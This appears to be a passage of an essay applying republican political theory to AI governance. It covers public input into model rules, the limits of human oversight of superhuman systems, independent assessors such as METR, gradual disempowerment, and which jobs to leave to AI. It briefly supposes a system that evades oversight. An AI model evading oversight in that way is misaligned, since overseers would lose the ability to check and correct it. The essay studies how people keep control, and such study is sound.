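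Aviv Ovadya and colleagues have proposed a newer scale, Democracy Levels, with AI companies in mind. It runs roughly from a company that decides alone, through one that lets public processes inform its decisions, to one that must follow what those processes decide. At the highest levels, the public process also chooses which questions to take up. This is useful because a binding vote on trivial questions would give people little power. A company that let the public choose only the model's name would score badly, even if it honored the result.

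Both scales put control by the people themselves at the top, so they measure progress towards authorial control. A republican needn't want the public to reach the top. Arnstein's seventh rung, delegated power, includes arrangements in which citizens can veto an official plan if negotiations fail. That might be enough for Pettit's purposes, but none of the exercises on model behaviour reaches that rung.

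### Is it worth asking people anyway?

A defender of consultation can point out that companies have learned from it. Anthropic's participants cared more about disability than the list of principles written by its staff suggested, and OpenAI's participants found ambiguous wording. The exercises are also recent and inexpensive. Huang and colleagues called their own highly imperfect, and it would be odd to let a first attempt with 1,002 Americans bind a model that people use worldwide.

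Revel and Pénigaud have a deeper reason not to make such results binding. They argue that a people has no existing collective will for the right method to uncover. Polls, Polis and AI-written summaries each build a somewhat different picture of what the public wants. They would use these pictures to help people understand one another and find common ground, and they warn that treating the output as a decision could itself lead to gradual disempowerment.

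In Collective Constitutional AI, the same participants would have produced a different constitution if the cut-off or the method of combining their votes had been different. If the result had been binding, whoever chose the formula would have had much of an author's power while appearing only to carry out the public's wishes.

This is a good argument against letting a survey write the rules, but a much weaker one against giving people the power to reject them. Someone who challenges a rule only has to show that it is bad, which they can do without speaking for the whole public.

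Huang and colleagues also hope that broad agreement will make a model's rules more legitimate. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair process. But participants can all have an equal say and still have very little influence if a company may discard whatever it dislikes. OpenAI admits that a process with many automated steps may also not seem legitimate because people find it hard to understand.

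In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) makes the republican case against trusting technology companies' good intentions. He argues that advertising and social media algorithms dominate users even when they do no harm, because companies can use them to shape what people do and think without having to answer for it. States struggle to hold these companies accountable, he adds, because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than legislators can act. On this view, a company that consults the public sincerely and usually takes the advice still dominates people, as a kindly master does.

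The case is slightly weaker for chatbots, because an unhappy user can switch to a competitor and OpenAI lets users override most of its defaults. But switching helps only if the competitor's rules are different, and few users will know enough about the rules to compare them. It also does nothing for a job applicant or a benefit claimant who faces an AI model that somebody else has chosen.

The public does not control the promises a company makes about its models. OpenAI has promised in the Spec never to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT deliberately less objective. This promise is important because Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interfering with her choices. Mowshowitz found that the October revision left this group of promises unchanged, but OpenAI wrote the promise and can delete it. Publication makes the promise riskier to break, since journalists would notice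 and a consumer protection agency might call it deception. Announcing a weaker promise in the next version would be much less risky.

Companies could give the public more power without asking it to write a specification. They could publish each important change a month before it takes effect and let a panel of citizens chosen by lot send it back with reasons. Urgent safety fixes would need an exception, and could perhaps take effect at once and go to the panel afterwards. The company would still make the final decision on any change the panel sent back, as the Commission does under the EU's yellow card procedure. To give the public more power than this, the company would have to let the panel block at least some changes, such as the removal of a promise to users.

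Lafont would object to letting a few people chosen by lot decide for everyone else, so it might work better for the panel to delay a decision rather than block it, giving a legislature or regulator time to act. The panel would also need its own money and staff, access to evidence of how the model behaves, and protection from a company that wanted to dissolve it. Meta's trust gives the Oversight Board some such protection, but a law requiring companies to keep such a panel would give more.

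## Can people keep an effective veto over AI systems that outperform them?

People could keep a legal veto over AI systems but lose it in practice, either because they can no longer tell good decisions from bad ones or because the consequences of refusing have become too severe. Even a panel with the legal power to block an AI company's changes would have to know which ones to block and be able to cope with the results.

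Suppose a region lets an AI system decide how much water to release from its reservoirs, and the system does this better than the engineers ever did. One winter it floods 40 farms, and the water authority explains that this kept a town dry. The farmers can appeal, and the regional council can overrule the system or switch it off.

### When overseers can't judge the work

Rost argues that theories of accountable government have always assumed what he calls cognitive comparability, meaning that the people in charge and the people they govern have roughly similar minds. Few members of parliament could set interest rates, for example, but with help from staff economists they can see whether inflation is near its target, question the central bank's governor and replace her. When one of these checks is weak, another can make up for it. A bank that publishes little about its reasoning still has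 to answer to a committee, and a governor who deflects the committee's questions may still lose her job.

National experts examine the European Commission's detailed rules, a court can annul its acts, and governments and a parliament can reject its proposals. Rost accepts that some domination remains even with these checks. They work as well as they do because enough people outside the Commission understand what it is doing.

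If nobody could follow an AI system's reasoning, he argues, legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination would all fail. Citizens couldn't tell whether they could accept its reasons, a committee couldn't assess the system's answers, and nobody would know which decisions to contest. If the council couldn't read the reservoir system's logs, summoning the operators to a hearing wouldn't help, because it couldn't assess their testimony either.

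Whether people can keep an effective veto depends largely on why they can't follow a system's reasoning. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to read the reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could read all of it and still not understand. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, although its developer kept its workings secret. COMPAS was opaque, but it was a simple statistical model that an expert could have understood. Better tools may let people read the reasoning of opaque AI systems too, but they wouldn't help if the reservoir system relied on relationships among thousands of variables that no one could understand.

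Rost expects that a system far more capable than any human will usually be incomprehensible, because limiting it to reasoning that people can follow would throw away much of its advantage. That may be too pessimistic. Specialists already divide up arguments that are too long for one person, and a system that can plan a river might also be good at explaining its plan in steps. He concedes that if the trouble turns out to be opacity, legitimacy becomes an engineering problem. He also assumes that the system is trying to do its job, so a system that evaded oversight would be a further problem.

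Rost's verdict on a superhuman system follows largely from its definition, since he defines such a system as beyond human understanding and then judges it by standards that require understanding. He replies to this objection that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards. That is a good defence of the standards, but it doesn't make the verdict depend less on the definition. It is more useful to ask how often people need to understand a system to check it.

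### Checking an answer without understanding it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute.

Mathematicians can check a proof in a similar way, by writing it in a formal language and having a small program confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed such a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. The original proof had relied on a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. A reader of Gonthier's version has to trust the checking program and understand what the theorem states, but doesn't have to follow the proof. This check would work no matter how much more intelligent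 than us the prover was.

A proof needs an exact statement of what counts as success. Engineers could ask for a proof that the reservoir system never lets the water rise above a safe level. The proof would be about a mathematical model of the river, so somebody would still have to judge whether the real river behaved like the model. No such proof could show that the farmers got a fair deal, because nobody could write a formula for that.

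People can also judge a system by its results. A government might let the system run half its reservoirs, chosen at random, leave the rest to engineers, and compare the damage. This would work well for ordinary winters but badly for rare disasters. Suppose the chance that a dam fails is 1% a year under the engineers and 2% under the system. The chance of getting through 50 years without a failure would be 61% under the engineers and 36% under the system, so the government would learn very little from a clean record.

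Rost argues that people need measures that capture what they care about in order to judge results, and that a very capable system may be the only one able to tell whether the measures do so. The system could also anticipate and shape the measures. He concludes that independent evaluation would require abilities that people lack. This conclusion goes too far for simple harms, because farmers can see for themselves that their barns are flooded. But they do need help to find out whether flooding ten farms would have been enough, and their complaint may depend on the answer.

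Another AI system could help people keep an effective veto. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had pairs of language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 60% without any help. The result is encouraging, but these judges could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it. People who can't follow the subject at all may side with the more persuasive debater, even when that debater is wrong.

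The region could also buy several systems and have them check one another's plans. But models from different developers often make the same mistakes, as the studies of hiring found, so a bad plan that one checker misses may get past the others too. Sometimes the checker is the same model. In one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from its models. Claude may well find errors, but outsiders have good reason to want other reviewers too.

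All these methods are weakest on value judgements. No trial can show how to weigh flooding a farmer's field against flooding a family's kitchen, and there is no known correct answer against which to check a debate about it. Several systems may agree only because their developers trained them on similar material. But an excellent forecaster has no special authority over what people should care about. Estlund calls the inference that whoever knows more should be in charge the expert/boss fallacy. If a helper can establish that flooding ten farms would have saved the town at a slightly higher risk to its hospital, the council can decide whether that risk was worth taking. The council is more likely to lose control if the system settles hundreds of such trade-offs and nobody notices that there was a choice.

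A gap in ability weakens a veto less than it weakens a right of review, because someone with a veto doesn't have to argue her case. But she still needs to know when to refuse. Suppose an AI system submits 100 plans to a council, and five are harmful. A competent council might block four of the harmful plans and ten of the good ones. A council that couldn't tell harmful plans from good ones and blocked 14 at random would stop fewer than one harmful plan on average, so it would affect which plans went ahead without controlling whether harmful ones did.

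The council could regain control by rejecting every plan it didn't understand. But it would then lose the benefits of the better plans, and this loss would grow as the system improved.

### What if nobody needs the people who object?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society without any hostile AI takeover or single technical breakthrough. In their account, institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people leverage even when they have few formal rights. For example, in April 1893, when most Belgian men had no vote, parliament rejected universal male suffrage and about 200,000 workers went on strike. Within a week parliament had given every man a vote, though it gave extra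 votes to men with property or education.

As AI systems take over more work, institutions need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few companies running AI has less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others. Companies that don't depend on workers can spend more on lobbying for rules that suit them, and a government that depends on those companies will find it hard to refuse. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that kept people in jobs that machines did better would lose business to its rivals, and a country that did so might fall behind its neighbours.

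People can keep a formal veto through all of this, even as using it becomes more harmful. In the reservoir system's first year, the council could switch it off and bring back the engineers. Ten years later, the engineers have retired, and developers have built houses on land that stays dry only because the system manages the river so precisely.

Suppose overruling the system costs *c*, and the council thinks there is a probability *p* that a plan will do harm *h*. Overruling is worthwhile only if *ph* is greater than *c*, or *h* is greater than *c*/*p*. When *c* is €1 million and *p* is 0.5, the council will overrule a plan that could do more than €2 million of harm. If *c* rises to €20 million and the council understands so little that *p* falls to 0.2, it will tolerate up to €100 million of potential harm, even though its legal powers have not changed. The higher cost alone would have raised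 the limit to €40 million, so poor understanding makes the effect of the higher cost considerably worse.

States that depend on oil revenue offer the nearest historical comparison. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, possibly because their rulers could fund themselves without bargaining with taxpayers. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remained one. This suggests strong institutions can keep a government responsive when it has a source of money other than taxes, but Norway still needed its people to do nearly all its work.

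Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. This is a good counterexample to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people tend to lose power when nobody needs their labour. But votes count partly because officials, police and soldiers carry out the result, and some of them would refuse to serve a government that ignored an election. If AI systems did these jobs, that safeguard would disappear unless somebody had designed the systems to refuse unlawful orders.

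AI could also give people leverage, for instance by helping tenants organise. But as with AI-written complaints, the other side can use the same tools, and a landlord can probably afford better ones.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out their assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment would anger voters long before it made them powerless, and they might elect a government that taxed or restricted automation. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can prevent this loss of power, though only with extensive research, regulation and international cooperation. However, voters would have to act while they could still easily use their veto, and a slow decline may never produce an obvious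 moment to do so.

### Who can check the frontier companies?

Outsiders already struggle to judge or stop the companies that build the most capable models. Inside those companies, AI is also taking over work that gave employees leverage. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses criticisms of Anthropic, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Worried employees can less easily hold up those tasks by refusing to do them.

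The best-known outside assessor is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to their models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. The models' limited ability is a poor basis for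 long-term reassurance, since Anthropic is working to make them more capable.

That review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic has since given a METR team much deeper access, which it compares to that of examiners who work inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe quite different terms.

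| | METR's October review | METR's team inside Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the assessors see? | Anthropic's internal risk report | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | A few models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Can the company block publication? | Yes, but it didn't | No | Yes, for results about models used only inside OpenAI |
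| Can it remove information? | Yes, but it removed nothing | Yes, in narrow categories set in advance | It can request the removal of non-public information |
| Can the assessors stop a release? | No | No | No |

Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI had to approve each staff member and can ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

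In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people spent four months inside OpenAI.

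METR's next assessment of Anthropic shows how much redactions matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR can therefore contradict Anthropic in public, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

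A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on AI research and development at the company. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December, saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster (White, 2026). According to her letter, METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, mostly because of AI. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Elected representatives are in a weak position because they have no other way to examine the evidence behind a finding that both METR and Anthropic consider serious.

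Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because some METR staff have close social ties to AI companies and partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The second point is more serious for a republican. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company. Publicity gives METR some influence, because Anthropic would face public criticism for removing it after a critical report. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

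Companies can also set limits on themselves, but they can later remove them. Critics cited by Mowshowitz say that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

Governments have so far relied mostly on cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. In November an MP asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model, and about proposals to let the American government temporarily halt AI development on safety grounds. The minister's answer mentioned testing, technical standards and international talks, but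 no British power to stop a release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. The power to withdraw a model may come too late for those risks. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI also prevents it from publishing what it finds about internal models.

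## What could be left to AI systems if people kept only the power to challenge?

Democracies already leave many important decisions to unelected people, such as judges, central bankers and the officials who count the unemployed. Pettit defends this practice, and his reasons help show which decisions people could also leave to AI systems.

### Why take decisions away from politicians?

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit relies on the old legal principle that nobody should judge their own case. The clearest example is politicians drawing their own electoral boundaries. Interest rates raise a similar problem, because a cut is popular at once, while any inflation it causes may arrive only after the next election. Voters also use official statistics to judge a government, so the government shouldn't control those statistics. In 2007 the Argentine government replaced the person in charge of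 measuring consumer prices. Official inflation then stayed around 10% in years when independent economists put it at 20% or more.

Pettit would extend the principle to public spending in marginal constituencies, where a few votes can decide who wins the seat. Governments are tempted to build large projects there to win votes, so a commission would have to approve them.

In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit (2024) distinguishes authorities with general powers, such as a legislature, from those with a single job, such as an electoral commission. He wants voters to elect the general authorities and governments to appoint the single-job ones by an open procedure that people can challenge. He argues that electing central bankers would give them motives that might conflict with their role.

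Pettit's argument supports giving an AI system a job such as electoral commissioner only if nobody who controls the system gains from its decisions. The system itself has no seat to lose, but a company that supplied the software for drawing boundaries while lobbying parliament would have an obvious interest in who won.

### International bodies

No electorate chooses the people who run most international organisations. In his 2002 paper, Pettit made three claims in their defence.

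He argued that the lack of elections matters less for these organisations than it would for a national government. Governments join them to do what they can't do alone, so they have good reason to look for useful policies and monitor the results. Officials also serve limited terms, which makes it hard for them to become a ruling clique.

He also thought international bodies can be easier to challenge than national governments. A few dozen governments can agree on an organisation's brief, insist on openness and set up an appeals process more easily than millions of scattered citizens can. Campaign groups can also join forces across borders. He made an exception for organisations that one country or group of countries dominates.

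His last claim was that international bodies can improve democracy at home. In the early 1990s, sex between men was still a crime in Tasmania, and the state's elected parliament refused to change the law. Nicholas Toonen, a Tasmanian campaigner, complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. This unelected committee found in 1994 that the law violated his right to privacy, and Australia's federal parliament then passed a law to override Tasmania's.

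But the committee could not change the law itself, and its finding had an effect because an elected parliament acted on it. Elected governments also write international organisations' briefs and can withdraw from them. Pettit thought withdrawal would be so damaging that it would hardly ever be a real option, but Britain left the EU about three and a half years after voting to leave. So the power to challenge is not the only control over these bodies. An AI system that replaced elected governments would have no elected body above it to write its brief or act on a successful complaint.

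### What do elections add?

Pettit has several reasons for keeping elections, and some of their benefits would be easier for an AI government to reproduce than others.

Competition for votes leads parties to propose new policies. An AI system could probably think of more policies than any party, but it would have no rival with something to gain from promoting the ones it had overlooked or rejected.

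Politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to keep their promises. An AI system might keep its promises more reliably, since people could test its behavior before giving it the job and it wouldn't have to overpromise to win an election.

Regular elections make it harder for a clique to hold on to power. A country could replace its AI system every five years for the same reason. But a clique might choose the replacement, or have the power to change the system's instructions in the meantime.

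The hardest benefit to replace is the strong collective check that elections provide. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit says that elections show people how much power they have when they act together. In Ingham and Lovett's game, people who would all like to act stay at home because each expects to be alone. An election solves this problem by giving them a date, a fairly safe way to act and a count of how many others agree. In June 1989 Poland's communist government let the opposition movement Solidarity compete for about a third of the seats in the lower house and all 100 in the senate. Solidarity won all those lower-house seats and 99 in the senate, and Poland had a non-communist prime minister within three months. Thousands of separate complaints could not have shown so clearly how little support the government had.

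Pettit adds that elections force rivals to accept free speech and free assembly in practice, because they all need to campaign. Protesters and litigants need these freedoms too. If nobody had to compete for votes, the freedoms would lose some of their most powerful defenders.

### Could AI find out what people want instead?

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", a computer called Multivac interviews one citizen and uses the answers to determine who should govern. Revel and Pénigaud use the story to ask why sophisticated AI that infers what the public wants shouldn't replace voting.

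The best case for replacing the power to make decisions with the power to challenge them begins with the weaknesses of voting. A ballot doesn't record why people made their choice or how much they care. The result can also depend on the counting rule, as in one of Revel and Pénigaud's examples, where seven voters rank three candidates.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
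|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

If the candidate with the most first choices wins, A wins. If a first choice is worth two points and a second choice one, B beats A by nine points to eight.

An AI system could interview everyone in their own language, ask about their reasons, and find, for example, that supporters of rival parties want the same new clinic. People too shy to speak at a public meeting could take part. The system could ask again every month instead of every four years. If a government then followed people's wishes more closely than parliaments do now, it is fair to ask what people would have lost.

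Revel and Pénigaud argue that people would lose equal control, contestability and accountability. Everyone can see that each vote counts once, but nobody can check that a language model gave two people's interviews equal weight. A model can also produce a plausible justification for almost any result, so a challenger would have trouble holding it to its reasons. It bears no moral responsibility for its answers, unlike an official who can be ashamed of a bad decision or lose her job over it. If people deferred to the system because they thought it superintelligent, they would do so blindly, since nobody would feel qualified to disagree.

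Some of these problems look fixable. A government could let people correct the summary of their own interview, have independent teams repeat the analysis with other models, and make a minister answer for the result. Models may also become more consistent than they were in early 2025, when Revel and Pénigaud were writing. But independent teams might reach different results, as the two counting rules do, and somebody would have to choose between them. Pettit saw a similar problem with government by constant referendum. An official body could turn the people's inconsistent votes into a coherent policy, but it would hold much of the power, and the people couldn't control how it used its discretion.

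The objection is strongest when people want to remove the government. An AI government that measured its own popularity would be judging its own case, and Pettit won't let politicians draw their own electoral boundaries for the same reason. Volunteers from rival parties can count paper ballots and see that the government has lost without trusting its account of what people want. AI interviews could be very useful between elections, but they are a poor substitute for an election that can remove whoever runs the interviews.

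### Four jobs for an AI system

Pettit's theory suggests some conditions for handing a public job to an AI system. Applying them to particular jobs, as below, is an analysis based on his theory and not a set of positions he has taken. Besides the checklist for an effective right to challenge, the main conditions are:

- An elected body sets a brief that is clear enough for others to tell when the system has departed from it.
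- A person or organisation answers for the results and can lose the job over them.
- Reviewers can judge the results without depending on the system or on whoever controls it.
- People can correct mistakes before they do irreversible harm.
- The elected body can take the job back at a cost it can bear.

| Job | What an AI system could do | What people would have to keep | What would rule it out |
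|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit decisions | Approve claims, and refuse them subject to appeal | The rules on who qualifies, and a tribunal whose rulings cover all similar cases | Officials can't change the result, or the tribunal relies on the same system |
| Interest rates | Recommend the rate most likely to meet an inflation target | The target, and a governor who can refuse | The bank can no longer set rates without the system |
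| Drafting laws | Write bills and alternatives to them | The power to propose, amend and reject | Legislators know the bill only through the system's own summary |
| General government | Give advice and do narrow jobs like those above | Elections, and command of the police and army | A complaints office is the only check |

Benefit decisions fit the weaker standard best, because each decision concerns one person and a tribunal can reverse it. But a family that loses its income may also lose its home before the hearing, so payments should continue until the appeal is over. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against losing €800 a month, hearings take three months, and 700 of them lose. Continuing to pay everyone would cost the state €1.68 million that it didn't owe and might never recover. Stopping the payments would wrongly leave the other 300 without an income for three months. A government that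 finds it too expensive to keep paying could speed up the hearings or have officials check refusals before they take effect. It would also need to audit a random sample of refusals, since many people never appeal.

**Interest rates.** A tribunal can't do much about a bad interest rate. If a rise bankrupts a builder, a later cut won't bring his firm back. Effective challenges have to come from legislators, economists and journalists, who can question the bank's forecasts and its record. Britain already has a suitable arrangement, in which the government sets the inflation target, the Bank of England chooses the rate, and the Treasury can give the bank orders in extreme economic circumstances. An AI system could recommend the rate if the bank's governor answered for the decision. But if nobody at the bank could produce a separate forecast, she would have little basis for rejecting the recommendation.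 The bank could have its economists choose a rate before seeing the system's recommendation, then publish both. Even if the economists were usually less accurate, they would stay in practice and could take over from the system.

Drafting laws looks like the safest job to leave to AI systems, because nothing they draft becomes law until the legislature votes for it. The job resembles the senate's in Harrington's plan. However, legislators should also be able to amend bills and write their own, so that whoever controls the system doesn't control the agenda. They also need time to read the bills. At 30 pages an hour, a legislator would need 30 hours to read a 900-page bill. She might ask an AI system for a summary instead, and if the same system wrote both, she could miss a clause that favoured its developer. It would be safer to have a legislator explain and defend every clause, and to have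 a system from another developer search the bill for hidden effects. Voters would still elect the legislature, so they would keep much more than the power to challenge.

**General government.** A benevolent AI with a complaints office would fail nearly every condition. A brief to "govern well" would give the office no clear standard for judging complaints. The office would also depend on the AI for its budget, for evidence and for police to enforce its rulings. Even if the AI always obeyed the office, people would be relying on its goodwill, as a slave relies on the goodwill of a kind master. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people's loss of influence over society could become effectively irreversible, and an appeal can't remedy that. If the office had its own money, command of the police and the power to switch the AI off, it would be the real government, and people would have good reason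 to want to elect it.

Refusing this kind of government could lead to more deaths. Suppose a benevolent AI would prevent thousands of deaths a year that elected governments fail to prevent. An elected government could save many of those people by taking the AI's advice, but some would die when voters or politicians rejected good advice. A republican has to accept those deaths to avoid having a master. Someone who doubts that domination is a separate evil may think that avoiding a master doesn't justify them.

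### What do AI leaders disagree about?

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view compare it to driving, which they think humans should do much less once the evidence shows that cars drive themselves more safely.

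Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

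Amodei replied on X that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accepted that AI may need limits when it helps to build the next AI systems. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks.

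Two of his rivals have also publicly rejected general government by AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei complained that some AI executives repeat slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. He has a point, because executives can promise "human control" without specifying who could overrule a system, or on what grounds. But the phrase "legitimate democratic processes" is also vague, since it could mean a legislature that can switch a system off or one that only receives reports about it.

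Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it doesn't settle the harder cases. Refusing someone a benefit is both a task and an exercise of government power over her. An AI system that decided what to reward in people would be governing them, but it might only be doing the calculations if an elected legislature made that decision and could change it.

The comparison with driving has a similar weakness, because passengers in a driverless car still choose where to go, and a legislature can still change the rules for such cars or ban them. Evidence that an AI system does a job better than people is a good reason to let it do the job, but not a good reason to give up the power to take the job back.

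Some people in the industry expect a handover to AI without wanting one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who said he did not prefer rule by AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not good. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Ball discusses how people can keep control of their institutions.

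Any handover by default would probably happen through many separate decisions to automate narrow jobs. Legislatures would then have to set conditions for each job as it came up, because they might never be asked to vote on general government by AI.
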